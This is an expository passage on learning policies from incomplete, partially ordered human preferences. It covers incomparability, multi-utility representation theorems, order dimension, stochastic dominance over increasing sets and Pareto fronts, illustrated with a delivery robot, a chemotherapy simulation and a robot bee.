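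The blog post *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) uses the example of a person deciding how to spend a school's money to distinguish not caring which of two outcomes happens from not knowing which one you prefer. Both may lead to the same behaviour, such as picking at random, but if we treat both as indifference, preferences are no longer transitive.

A supporter of scalar utility might reply that people notice only differences above a certain size. Suppose Fast has utility 0, Careful 0.8 and Fast+ 1.5, and the overseer notices only differences greater than 1. The overseer sees that Fast+ is better than Fast, but the other two differences are too small to notice. A single utility function then fits all three judgements. Economists call a ranking with such a threshold a semiorder.

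We can test this explanation by improving the other option too. Let Careful+ score 0 for speed and 11 for care, and suppose the overseer prefers it to Careful but not to Fast. No threshold can explain these judgements together with the earlier ones. Each improved delivery's utility would have to exceed its original's by more than the threshold, so their total utility would exceed the originals' total by more than twice the threshold. But Fast+ can exceed Careful by at most the threshold, and Careful+ can exceed Fast by at most the threshold, so their total can exceed the originals' total by at most twice the threshold.

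### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Another reply is that Fast is better, Careful is better, or they are exactly equal, and the overseer doesn't know which. Judgements 1 and 3 would then express ignorance. Since the overseer knows the scores, they would have to not know the right trade-off between speed and care.

This reply is plausible for claims about value, because people can be wrong about what is valuable. It is weaker for preference learning, which usually aims to learn the overseer's own ranking. If the overseer has all the facts and still has no rate for trading one objective against another, it isn't clear what would make any particular rate correct. Laboratory experiments can help determine whether a hesitant overseer has a hidden ranking or no ranking, but they can't show that a hidden ranking always exists.

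Even if the overseer merely doesn't know the exchange rate between care and speed, the robot doesn't automatically get a total order. Suppose the overseer thinks a point of care is equally likely to be worth half a point of speed or two points of speed. Measured in points of speed, Careful is worth either 5 or 20, averaging 12.5, and beats Fast, which is worth 10. Measured in points of care, Fast is worth either 20 or 5, averaging 12.5, and beats Careful, which is worth 10. Averaging over the possible rates ranks the two, but the ranking depends on the unit, and the overseer's uncertainty doesn't determine which unit to use.

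John Broome offers a different account in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). If Fast is improved a little at a time while Careful stays fixed, Fast is clearly worse than Careful at first and clearly better eventually. On Raz's account, it is false in the zone between that either is better. Broome argues that in this zone it is probably neither true nor false that Fast is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

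His argument depends on the principle that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose Raz is right about the zone, but its upper edge is vague. Then for some delivery near the edge, it is false that Careful is better and indeterminate whether the delivery is better. But by the principle, the delivery is better, so this is not indeterminate. Raz's zone would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and it is hard to believe that one tiny gain in speed takes the robot out of it. The argument's weak point is the principle, and critics such as Erik Carlson have offered counterexamples to it.

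If Broome is right, there is still no settled total order to give the robot. A common way to model vagueness is to list all the precise rankings compatible with what the overseer means by "better". One option is definitely better than another if it is better in every ranking on the list. These definite comparisons form a partial order, much as comparisons do on Raz's account.

The two accounts can still recommend different trajectories. Suppose every ranking on the list is based on a weighted sum of speed and care, so Middling never comes first. Middling is then definitely not the best, although no single trajectory definitely beats it. Someone who thinks the incomparability is only vagueness has a reason to drop Middling, even though it is on the Pareto front. That reason disappears if the list also includes a ranking by the lower of the two scores, which puts Middling first.

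Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the options are incomparable. She proposes that two options can compare in a fourth way, by being "on a par" rather than better, worse or equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a small improvement to one wouldn't change that, so they aren't equals either. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine a sequence of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the sequence, including Michelangelo.

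The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, so critics can question whether the principle holds at every step. But the dispute between parity and incomparability makes little difference to choosing a target for the robot. If Fast and Careful are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other. This literature defines such trajectories as incomparable, so the maximal trajectories are the same under both views.

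Chang's sequence shows that Pareto dominance is a crude model of how an overseer ranks deliveries. Fast dominates a delivery that scores (0, 0), but not one that scores (0, 1). Yet an overseer who can't give an exact exchange rate between speed and care may still be sure that ten points of speed are worth more than one point of care. An order that allows incomparability can still rank some deliveries where speed and care conflict.

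### From one utility to a set of utilities

A single number can't represent incomplete preferences exactly, so Aumann's theory requires utility to match preference in only one direction. If A is preferred to B, then A has the higher expected utility, but A may have the higher expected utility without being preferred. The sum of the robot's speed and care scores is a utility of this type.

Maximizing a utility of this kind finds one maximal option, because any option preferred to it would have a higher utility. But the utility is not unique, and different ones may select different maximal options. Continuity assumptions also require more care without completeness. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger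 continuity assumption.

To represent the unranked pairs as well, we need several utilities. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, studied when a vector utility u = (u₁, …, uₙ) can reproduce a partial order exactly:

A ≽ B exactly when uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B) for every i

Two options are incomparable if the utilities disagree about which is better. Ok proved results of this type for preferences that are "in a sense, not too incomplete", with utilities that are continuous or satisfy a weaker form of continuity.

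A later theorem by Özgür Evren and Ok makes the limit on incompleteness precise using the order's width, the size of the largest set in which no two options are comparable. A finite vector utility exists if the width is finite, the options at least as good as any given option form a closed set, and the space of options has a countable basis, a technical condition that ordinary Euclidean space meets. The vector needs at most as many entries as the width. These conditions all hold when there are finitely many trajectories. The robot's order has width 3 because Fast, Careful and Middling are mutually incomparable, so it needs at most three utilities.

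Those results concern options with certain outcomes. As with total orders, ranking the trajectories doesn't determine how to rank lotteries over them. A coin flip between Fast and Careful has expected scores of (5, 5), which beat Middling's (4, 4). If we changed Middling's scores to (6, 6), all pairwise comparisons among the four trajectories would stay the same, but Middling would beat the coin flip.

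Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), solved the problem for lotteries. They show that there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x) for every u in U

One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every utility in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. Their theorem has the following conditions:

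- The outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of trajectories does.
- The preference relation over lotteries is reflexive and transitive.
- It satisfies the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- It is closed. This means that if one sequence of lotteries approaches L, another approaches M, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then L is at least as good as M.

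The last condition replaces the earlier continuity axiom, which required a break-even probability and so would bring back much of the completeness we wanted to avoid. The weaker condition requires only that if mixing L into M gives something better than N, however small the share of L, then M must be at least as good as N. This is enough when there are finitely many trajectories, but McCarthy and colleagues prove that it is not enough when the set of outcomes is infinite.

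Two utility functions are enough to represent the overseer from the previous section, who preferred a gamble between Fast and Careful to Middling when the chance of Fast was above 0.8, preferred Middling when that chance was below 0.3, and had no ranking in between. Both functions give Fast 1 and Careful 0, but one gives Middling 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8. If the chance of Fast is 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.9 under both functions, so it is better than Middling. If the chance is 0.5, the gamble is worth more than Middling under the first function and less under the second, so the two are incomparable.

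The utilities in the set don't have to be the original objectives. Suppose the overseer is sure only that a point of care is worth between half a point and two points of speed. The two extreme rates give these utilities:

| Trajectory | Speed + ½ × care | Speed + 2 × care |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 5 | 20 |
| Middling | 6 | 12 |
| Poor | 4.5 | 9 |

Fast, Careful and Middling now all beat Poor, although only Middling dominated it on the original scores. The three remain mutually incomparable. Fast+ scores 11 in both columns, so it beats Fast but not Careful, as in the small-improvement argument. A set of utilities can therefore include whatever the overseer knows about the trade-off.

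More than one set of utilities can represent the same preferences. Adding the average of two utilities to the set changes no comparison, because a lottery that scores higher under both utilities also scores higher under their average. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is still unique in a well-defined sense. Roughly, two sets represent the same preferences if each generates the same utilities through weighted sums with non-negative weights, added constants and limits.

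Even without completeness, the theorem still excludes some preferences, such as those of an overseer who compares expected speed first and uses expected care only to break ties. Suppose one lottery has slightly higher expected speed, and a second has expected care that is higher by a fixed amount. As the speed advantage shrinks toward zero, the overseer prefers the first lottery at every step, but in the limit the speeds are equal and the overseer prefers the second. The preferences are therefore not closed, and the theorem requires them to be.

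### Order dimension

The number of utilities needed to represent a partial order depends on its order dimension, a concept that Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. The dimension is the smallest number of total orders that together reproduce the partial order, meaning that A is at least as good as B in the partial order exactly when it is at least as good in every total order.

For the robot, ranking the original trajectories by speed gives one order and ranking them by care gives the other:

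| Rank | By speed | By care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Careful |
| 2 | Middling | Middling |
| 3 | Poor | Poor |
| 4 | Careful | Fast |

Both orders put Middling above Poor. They disagree about the other five pairs, which Pareto dominance does not rank. One total order would not be enough because it would rank all six pairs, so the dimension is 2.

The two orders are not unique. We could replace them with "Fast, Careful, Middling, Poor" and "Middling, Poor, Careful, Fast". These also agree only that Middling is above Poor, but neither is a ranking by speed or by care. An agent that knew only which trajectories beat which could work out that two orders are enough, but not that the overseer was thinking about speed and care.

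Some partial orders cannot be represented with only two utilities. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives an example with six options. We can build the same order from six deliveries by a robot whose goals are speed, care and quiet. Three deliveries each achieve a different goal, and the other three each achieve a different pair of goals. A one-goal delivery ranks below the two-goal deliveries that include its goal and is incomparable with the one that lacks it.

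To reproduce this, some total order must put the speed-only delivery above the care-and-quiet one. Otherwise every order would rank care-and-quiet at least as high, and the pair would be comparable. The same is true of care-only and speed-and-quiet, and of quiet-only and speed-and-care. No single order can do this for two goals. An order that put speed-only above care-and-quiet and care-only above speed-and-quiet would contain a cycle, because care-and-quiet is above care-only and speed-and-quiet is above speed-only. Each of the three goals therefore needs its own order, so the dimension is 3.

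With more goals, the same construction needs more orders, and Candeal gives an infinite version that no finite number of utilities can represent. He also proves that, for a countable set of options, a finite number of total orders is enough exactly when a finite number of utilities is. This equivalence can fail for uncountable sets. For example, if speed and care can each be any real number and care only breaks ties in speed, one total order is enough, but no finite number of utilities can represent it.

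Computing the dimension is hard in general. Fast algorithms can check whether a finite partial order has dimension at most 2, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether the dimension is at most 3 is NP-complete. Checking three proposed orders is easy, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find them, or show that none exist, in time polynomial in the number of options. Finding a vector utility with as few entries as possible is therefore also hard, as Drago, Mussi and Metelli noted for trajectories in 2025.

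In practice, the designer may not need to compute the dimension. Drago and colleagues assume the number of objectives is known, since the designer has to tell the expert which criteria to judge. If it is unknown, they suggest estimating it from data, for instance by testing how well models with different numbers of objectives predict comparisons held back from training.

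## From partly ordered trajectories to non-dominated policies

A designer who accepts incomparable trajectories still has to choose a policy. Each policy gives a lottery over trajectories, and a partial order on trajectories doesn't rank these lotteries, so the designer also needs a rule for comparing policies. Researchers have several such rules, which rank different pairs of policies and so lead to different Pareto fronts.

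The most cautious rule is strict dominance, under which one policy beats another only if every trajectory it can produce is better than every trajectory the other can produce. A policy that always produces Middling beats one that always produces Poor. But suppose one policy produces Middling 90% of the time and Poor 10% of the time, while another does the reverse. The first is clearly better, but strict dominance doesn't rank them because either policy can produce either outcome. In an uncertain environment, most policies have outcomes that overlap like this, so nearly all of them are on the front.

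### Increasing sets

For totally ordered trajectories, stochastic dominance is a more useful rule. For each trajectory, it compares the two policies' chances of producing that trajectory or a better one. One policy dominates another if its chance is never lower and is higher for at least one trajectory. In the example above, the first policy has a 90% chance of Middling and the second has a 10% chance. Both are certain to produce Poor or better, so the first dominates.

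*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) extended this rule to partial orders with a method William Massey published in 1987. The method uses increasing sets, which are sets of trajectories that include every trajectory at least as good as any of their members. For the robot, the set containing only Middling is increasing, but the set containing only Poor is not, because it leaves out Middling.

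To compare two policies, we choose a family of increasing sets and check how likely each policy is to produce a trajectory in each set. Fürnkranz and colleagues use one set per trajectory, containing that trajectory and everything at least as good. They also include the empty set and the set of all trajectories, which never distinguish two policies. In their example with four trajectories, D is the best, A is the worst, and B and C lie between them and are incomparable. Policy P produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, while policy P′ produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

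| Set | Members | P | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| At least B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

P is at least as likely as P′ to land in every set, so P dominates, even though B and C remain incomparable.

Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Massey for the result that this relation is transitive if the family of sets is strongly separating and is a determining class. The family is strongly separating if, whenever x is not at least as good as y, some set in it contains y but not x. It is a determining class, roughly, if a policy's probabilities for these sets determine its probability for every trajectory.

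The rule is transitive even without strong separation or a determining class. If, for every set, P's probability is at least as high as P′'s and P′'s is at least as high as P″'s, then P's is at least as high as P″'s. Strong separation ensures that always producing x dominates always producing y only if x is at least as good as y in the original order. With a determining class, two policies tie only if they produce every trajectory with the same probability.

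Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it. In order theory, such a policy is called maximal, and there may be many of them. An action is optimal in a state if some optimal policy takes it there. To rank the other actions, they remove the optimal policies, find the non-dominated ones among the rest, call their actions second-best, and repeat. This ranks every action, sometimes with ties, so it adds comparisons that the overseer never made. If we apply the same procedure to the robot's trajectories, Poor is second-best and ranks below Fast, although the overseer did not rank those two.

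### Which increasing sets to use

The family that Fürnkranz and colleagues chose leaves out some increasing sets. In the four-trajectory example, one is {B, C, D}, which contains every trajectory except the worst. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares three families from Massey's work, using an order of the same shape. The strong order uses every increasing set. The weak order uses the family of Fürnkranz and colleagues. The weak* order has one set for each trajectory x, containing every trajectory that x does not equal or beat.

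In one of their examples, policy Q produces A 20% of the time, B 50% of the time and C 30% of the time. Policy R produces A 50% of the time, B 20% of the time and D 30% of the time.

| Increasing set | Q | R | Orders that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| C, D | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.5 | strong, weak* |

The weak order ranks R above Q, the weak* order ranks Q above R, and the strong order leaves them incomparable. All three would agree if the trajectories were totally ordered.

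Under the weak order, R dominates Q, which is hard to accept because R ends in the worst outcome half the time and Q only a fifth of the time. If D is worth 1, B and C are each worth 0.9, and A is worth 0, which is consistent with the overseer's order, then Q has an expected utility of 0.72 and R has 0.48. The weak* order errs in the opposite direction because it doesn't reflect that only R can produce D. The strong order ranks two policies only if every expected-utility maximizer who shares the overseer's order on trajectories would agree.

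### Counting wins

Under another rule, one policy beats another if, when each is run once, its run is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. This pairwise-probability rule suits preference learning because the overseer provides comparisons of runs. However, it can produce cycles among policies even when the trajectories have a total order.

Suppose the overseer ranks five deliveries from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the robot has three policies:

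| Policy | Deliveries it produces |
|---|---|
| Steady | 3 always |
| Bold | 5 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.6 |
| Patchy | 4 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4 |

Steady beats Bold whenever Bold produces delivery 2, which happens 60% of the time. Bold beats Patchy whenever Bold produces delivery 5, or produces delivery 2 while Patchy produces delivery 1, so Bold wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. But Patchy beats Steady 60% of the time.

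Each policy loses to another, so all three are dominated and the front is empty. Stochastic dominance ranks none of these pairs, so its front contains all three. If the robot may also pick one of the three at random before each delivery, none of them beats the mixture that picks Steady about 41% of the time and the others about 29% each. But the rule still doesn't give a ranking, because it isn't transitive.

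### A simulated chemotherapy study

Fürnkranz and colleagues defined optimality with increasing sets, but their learning algorithm counts wins. They tested it on a cancer treatment simulation that other researchers had designed for ordinary reinforcement learning. The simulation tracks a patient's tumour size and the treatment's toxicity over six months, and the agent picks a dose each month. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the risk of death increases with both tumour size and toxicity.

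The designers of the simulation had needed four thresholds and eight utility scores to define a reward, including a score of −60 for a patient's death. They had noticed themselves that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered −60 arbitrary and used a partial order on treatments instead:

- If the patient survives only one of two treatments, that treatment is better.
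- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity during the six months and its final tumour size are both no greater.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable, although a tie might seem more natural.

Training used 1,000 virtual patients and four doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and the maximum acceptable dose, 1.0). To compare two doses for a patient in a given condition, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of treatments. One treatment in each pair started with the first dose and the other with the second, and both then followed the current policy. If one dose won significantly more often, the algorithm recorded a preference for it. A separate classifier for each pair of doses learned to predict the winner from the patient's condition, and the classifiers' votes ranked the doses. The algorithm then repeated the process with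 the resulting policy, up to ten times.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new patients against four policies that each gave a constant dose and one that picked doses at random. None of the six policies dominated another on average toxicity and tumour size. Randomly mixing the constant-dose policies could outperform the random policy, but not the learned one. They report that the learned policy also ranked best on survival and that the differences were statistically significant.

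The study was an early demonstration that an agent can learn a sensible treatment without anyone assigning a numerical value to death. It is weaker evidence about Pareto fronts, because the algorithm learned only one policy and the study did not compare it with a policy trained on the −60 reward. Adding up votes ranks all four doses for every patient, even when some are incomparable, and nobody chose the resulting trade-off between toxicity and tumour size. Counting wins also implicitly sets how much death matters, because a dose gets one win if the patient survives only under that dose, and also one win if the patient survives under both doses but has slightly lower toxicity and a slightly smaller tumour under that one.

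### Averaging the scores

The rules so far use only the order of the trajectories. If the designer also has a vector utility u, such as the robot's scores for speed and care, a simpler rule is to average each score over the trajectories a policy produces:

J(π) = Σ d(τ)·u(τ)

Here d(τ) is the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, and the sum runs over all trajectories. One policy dominates another if its averages Pareto-dominate the other's, which is the usual definition in multi-objective reinforcement learning.

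Under this rule, a coin flip between Fast and Careful dominates Middling, by (5, 5) to (4, 4). Generalized stochastic dominance disagrees:

| Set | Coin flip | Always Middling |
|---|---|---|
| At least Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least Middling | 0 | 1 |
| At least Poor (Middling or Poor) | 0 | 1 |

The coin flip is more likely to land in the first two sets, and always producing Middling is more likely to land in the last two, so the policies are incomparable. Using all the increasing sets doesn't change this. If the robot can choose only between these two policies, always producing Middling is on the Pareto front under stochastic dominance but not under average scores.

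Stochastic dominance does not rank Middling and the coin flip because it uses only the order of the trajectories. That order would be the same if Middling scored (6, 6) and beat the coin flip. If the scores are meaningful, stochastic dominance discards information the designer has.

But the coin flip's (5, 5) is an average that no single delivery scores, since each one is either Fast or Careful. Comparing averages is right if the overseer values a delivery by a weighted sum of its scores. For any weights that add up to 1, the coin flip is then worth 5 on average and Middling 4. But an overseer who values each delivery by the lower of its two scores gets 0 from every delivery under the coin flip and 4 from Middling, and should reject the coin flip.

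The strong order and the comparison of average scores both follow the pattern in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, where every utility in a set must agree for one policy to rank above another. Comparing average scores uses only speed and care, while the strong order uses every utility that respects the partial order. A larger set makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, so the front can only grow. A designer choosing between these rules is therefore deciding how much to assume about the sizes of the differences between trajectories.

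### Dominance without a chosen utility

Drago and colleagues (2025) ask what we can say about policies if we know only the preferences. They call a vector utility compatible with a partial order if it reproduces the order exactly, including the incomparable pairs. Every partial order on finitely many trajectories has infinitely many compatible utilities, and a policy that is Pareto-optimal under one may not be under another. They therefore count one policy as dominating another only if it does so under every compatible utility.

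This can leave policies incomparable even if the trajectories are totally ordered. In one of their examples, two policies produce four ranked trajectories with these probabilities:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second policy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the trajectories are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy has the higher expected value, 2.9 against 2.7. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, it has the lower expected value, 7.7 against 8.1. Both sets of values are consistent with the ranking, so neither policy dominates the other. A designer who has a total order on trajectories but no utility function may therefore still have several policies on the Pareto front.

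For a total order, Drago and colleagues prove that two policies can be compared by adding up each policy's probabilities from the best trajectory down and comparing the running totals, without checking infinitely many utilities. The first policy's totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and the second's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The first policy is ahead after two trajectories and behind after three, so they are incomparable. This test checks for ordinary stochastic dominance, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of trajectories.

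For a partial order, one policy dominates another if it passes this test in every tie-free completion of the order. If 20 trajectories are all incomparable, there are 20! such completions, or about 2.4 × 10^18. Drago and colleagues had no efficient method and conjectured that the problem is hard. Their poster, *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, lists it as an open question.

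The conjecture seems too pessimistic. In any completion, the top n trajectories form an increasing set, and every increasing set is at the top of some completion. The test is therefore the same as Massey's strong order. We can check whether a policy fails it by searching for the increasing set in which its rival has the largest advantage. This is the maximum closure problem, which minimum-cut algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of trajectories.

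That number is the larger obstacle because it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The earlier 20-step robot has 40^20 possible trajectories, which are far too many to list, let alone compare.

### Building a vector utility

To train an agent with standard methods, a designer needs to express preferences as numbers. Drago and colleagues prove that the smallest compatible utility has as many entries as the order dimension, which makes it NP-hard to construct. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a number of entries within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum, where n is the number of trajectories and ε is any positive constant.

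A faster method may use more total orders than necessary. It divides the trajectories into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which every pair is comparable. For each chain, it builds a total order that places each member of the chain above everything incomparable to it. For any two incomparable trajectories, one order ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, so together the orders reproduce the original partial order.

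For the robot, the chains are Middling with Poor, Fast alone, and Careful alone. One possible result is:

| Rank | Middling and Poor's order | Fast's order | Careful's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middling | Fast | Careful |
| 2 | Poor | Middling | Middling |
| 3 | Fast | Poor | Poor |
| 4 | Careful | Careful | Fast |

Numbering the ranks in each column gives a utility with three entries, one more than the robot needs. The method takes time polynomial in the number of trajectories, so it has the same difficulty with long runs.

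### From utilities to step rewards

A compatible utility scores whole trajectories, while efficient algorithms need a reward for each step. Drago and colleagues look for the utility and the step rewards that fit each other best. For a total order, they minimize

η = Σ (u(τ) − r(τ))²

where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory τ. The best trajectory must have utility 1 and the worst 0, and trajectories next to each other in the ranking must differ by at least some fixed amount. The designer chooses all the other utilities, together with the rewards, to make the fit as good as possible. This is a convex quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. For a partial order, the program does the same for every total order in the chosen set at once.

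If the smallest possible error, η*, is zero, step rewards can represent the preferences exactly. Otherwise, Drago and colleagues show that, for a utility with m entries, for every policy on either front there is a policy on the other whose total shortfall over the m entries is at most 2√(mη*).

The fit can be very poor for the overseer who wants the robot to return by the same corridor it took out. Suppose there are two corridors, and the robot's state at the far end doesn't record which one it used. A trip with matching corridors is worth 1 and any other trip is worth 0. Together, the two matching trips use the same steps as the two mismatched ones, so both pairs must have the same total reward. The best fit gives each of the four trips 0.5, so η* is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Under these rewards every policy is optimal, including one that always goes out on the left and returns on the right.

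The bound in this case is 2, which is uninformative because a policy can't lose more than 1. The bound can also be uninformative when the fit is good, since η* accumulates errors over all trajectories. If 10,000 trajectories are each off by 0.01, η* is again 1 and the bound is again 2. The proof of the theorem shows that, with a single utility, the loss is at most twice the largest error on any one trajectory, which gives a more useful bound of 0.02 here.

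### Partly ordered goals

The number of trajectories matters less if the overseer cares about only a few features of each run. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, use the example of a robot bee that pollinates a garden. Its owner distinguishes four outcomes by which flowers the bee pollinates and in what order:

1. tulips first, then at least one other kind
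2. two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids
3. only tulips
4. at most one kind, and no tulips

Outcome 1 is the best and outcome 4 the worst, while 2 and 3 are incomparable.

The planner uses an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run step by step and tracks which outcome the bee has achieved so far. It combines the automaton's state with the garden's state, so that the final state of a run reveals its outcome. For each outcome, it then sets the objective of maximizing the probability of that outcome or a better one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is also non-dominated under the weak order. Four outcomes therefore require four objectives, however many trajectories there are, and one of the four probabilities is 1 under every policy.

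In their simulation, the bee has enough battery for 12 steps, a bird can force it to hide, and it can't pollinate in the rain. The combined model had 36,649 states. Rahmani and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed the best policy for each. Three of the resulting policies show how much the front can vary:

| Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
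| 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 15% | 56% | 27% | 2% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first policy often ends in outcome 3 because the bee runs out of time after pollinating only the tulips. None of the 100 policies dominated another. Theory predicts this for positive weights, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. Some policies on the front are nearly identical, and two of the ten that the paper lists differ by only one percentage point on each outcome.

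The same weights can also lead to very different behaviour when the environment changes. With equal weights, the bee achieved outcome 3 in 70% of runs and outcome 2 in 5%. When Rahmani and colleagues made the bee's movements unreliable, outcome 3 fell to 12% and outcome 2 rose to 82%.

The weak order keeps the number of objectives small, but it has the flaw shown by comparing Q and R. The 2024 paper also covers the strong order. For this garden, the strong order requires only one more objective, the probability of avoiding outcome 4, but the number of increasing sets can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

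In the 2024 paper, Rahmani and colleagues also build the automaton automatically from a partly ordered list of goals, such as "eventually pollinate the tulips". A run can meet several goals at once, so they also need a rule for ranking runs. For each run, they keep only the most preferred goals it meets. One run is at least as good as another if every goal kept for the first is at least as good as some goal kept for the second.

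This rule can produce an odd ranking when goals are incomparable. Suppose the delivery robot has the goals "be fast" and "be careful", and neither ranks above the other. The rule then ranks a run that is only fast strictly above a run that is both fast and careful. The fast run counts as at least as good because its one goal matches a goal of the other run. The reverse fails because "be careful" is not at least as good as "be fast". The garden avoids this problem because its four outcomes never overlap. For the delivery robot, the designer would have to add "be fast and careful" as a third goal and rank it above the other two.

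## The view that the front is a set of candidates for one later choice

The robot bee's planner computed 100 policies, none of which dominated another, but the bee can follow only one on each flight. If the delivery robot's front contains Fast, Careful and Middling, it too can follow only one at a time. The utility-based view of multi-objective decision-making starts from the need to choose one later. Its supporters assume that the user has, or will form, a total order on policies that the designer doesn't know at training time. The learner should therefore keep every policy that could turn out to be the best.

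In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) assume that someone always selects the final policy by turning its expected scores into a single utility, even if only in the user's head. They contrast this with an "axiomatic" approach, which assumes that the Pareto front is the solution. On the utility-based view, the front is the right set to compute only if it follows from what the designer knows about the user's utility and which policies the user would accept.

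### Reasons to postpone the choice

Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios, two of which call for several policies. In one of these, the unknown weights scenario, the weights become known only after planning. For example, a public transport system might have to balance delays against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily and computing a new plan each day would take too long. The planner can compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for every price, then use the one that is optimal for the day's price.

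In the decision support scenario, nobody can state the weights at any stage. A new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision might belong to a committee whose members disagree. Roijers and colleagues think that pricing the view by the fall in nearby house prices forces people to express their preferences unnaturally. They argue that choosing from a set of actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

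In the known weights scenario, the designer knows the utility function from the start and needs only one policy. Multi-objective methods may still help, because a non-linear utility is generally not a sum of step rewards.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds scenarios in which the agent questions the user during training, the user's preferences change over time, or the user reviews a policy before running it and picks another. Hayes and colleagues also object to the usual practice of adjusting a single reward until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable, because the engineer has to guess at trade-offs that someone else should make and nobody sees the policies that the search missed.

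As an example, they compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some better policies. Each utility function still gives a single number, so the comparison supports trying many trade-offs, which a designer could also do with ordinary rewards.

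### Every maximal option is a possible optimum

The utility-based view has a simple mathematical basis. In a finite set, an option is maximal exactly when some completion of the partial order puts it at the top, alone or tied. (The completions here also keep any ties in the partial order.)

Suppose first that a completion puts x at the top. If some y were better than x in the partial order, the completion would keep y above x, and x would not be at the top. So no option is better than x, which means x is maximal.

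Now suppose x is maximal. We build a completion by the earlier method, which ranks a maximal option and its ties first, then repeats with the remaining options. This time, we choose x for the first rank.

The result is a total order with x at the top, and it keeps every strict preference. Suppose a is better than b. When we placed b, we chose b or an option tied with it because no remaining option was better. By transitivity, a is better than the chosen option, so a can't have been among the remaining options. We must already have placed a in a higher rank.

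Fast ranks first in three of the twelve tie-free completions of the robot's partial order, Careful in three and Middling in six. This doesn't make Middling twice as likely as Fast or Careful to be the best. Middling ranks first in more completions only because putting it first already places it above Poor, so the other three trajectories can take any order.

The maximal options are therefore exactly the options that could be best once the overseer's ranking is complete. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) proves a version that also covers infinite sets, under a consistency condition. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) gives an example in which some maximal options are not at the top of the completion closest to the partial order, so that completion alone isn't enough to identify them all.

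Someone who agrees with Raz that Fast and Careful have no common measure can accept every step of the proof and keep the same three trajectories, because the theorem doesn't show that the overseer has a completion in mind. The two views differ when the overseer chooses more than once. If the overseer picks Fast over Careful on Monday, then Careful over the slightly faster Fast+ on Tuesday, each choice fits some completion, but no completion fits both. A completion that fit both would have to rank Fast at least as high as Careful and Careful at least as high as Fast+, and therefore Fast at least as high as Fast+, even though Fast+ is better. A supporter of the utility-based view has to conclude that the overseer made a mistake or changed their mind. Someone who thinks Careful is incomparable with both Fast and Fast+ doesn't have to conclude either.

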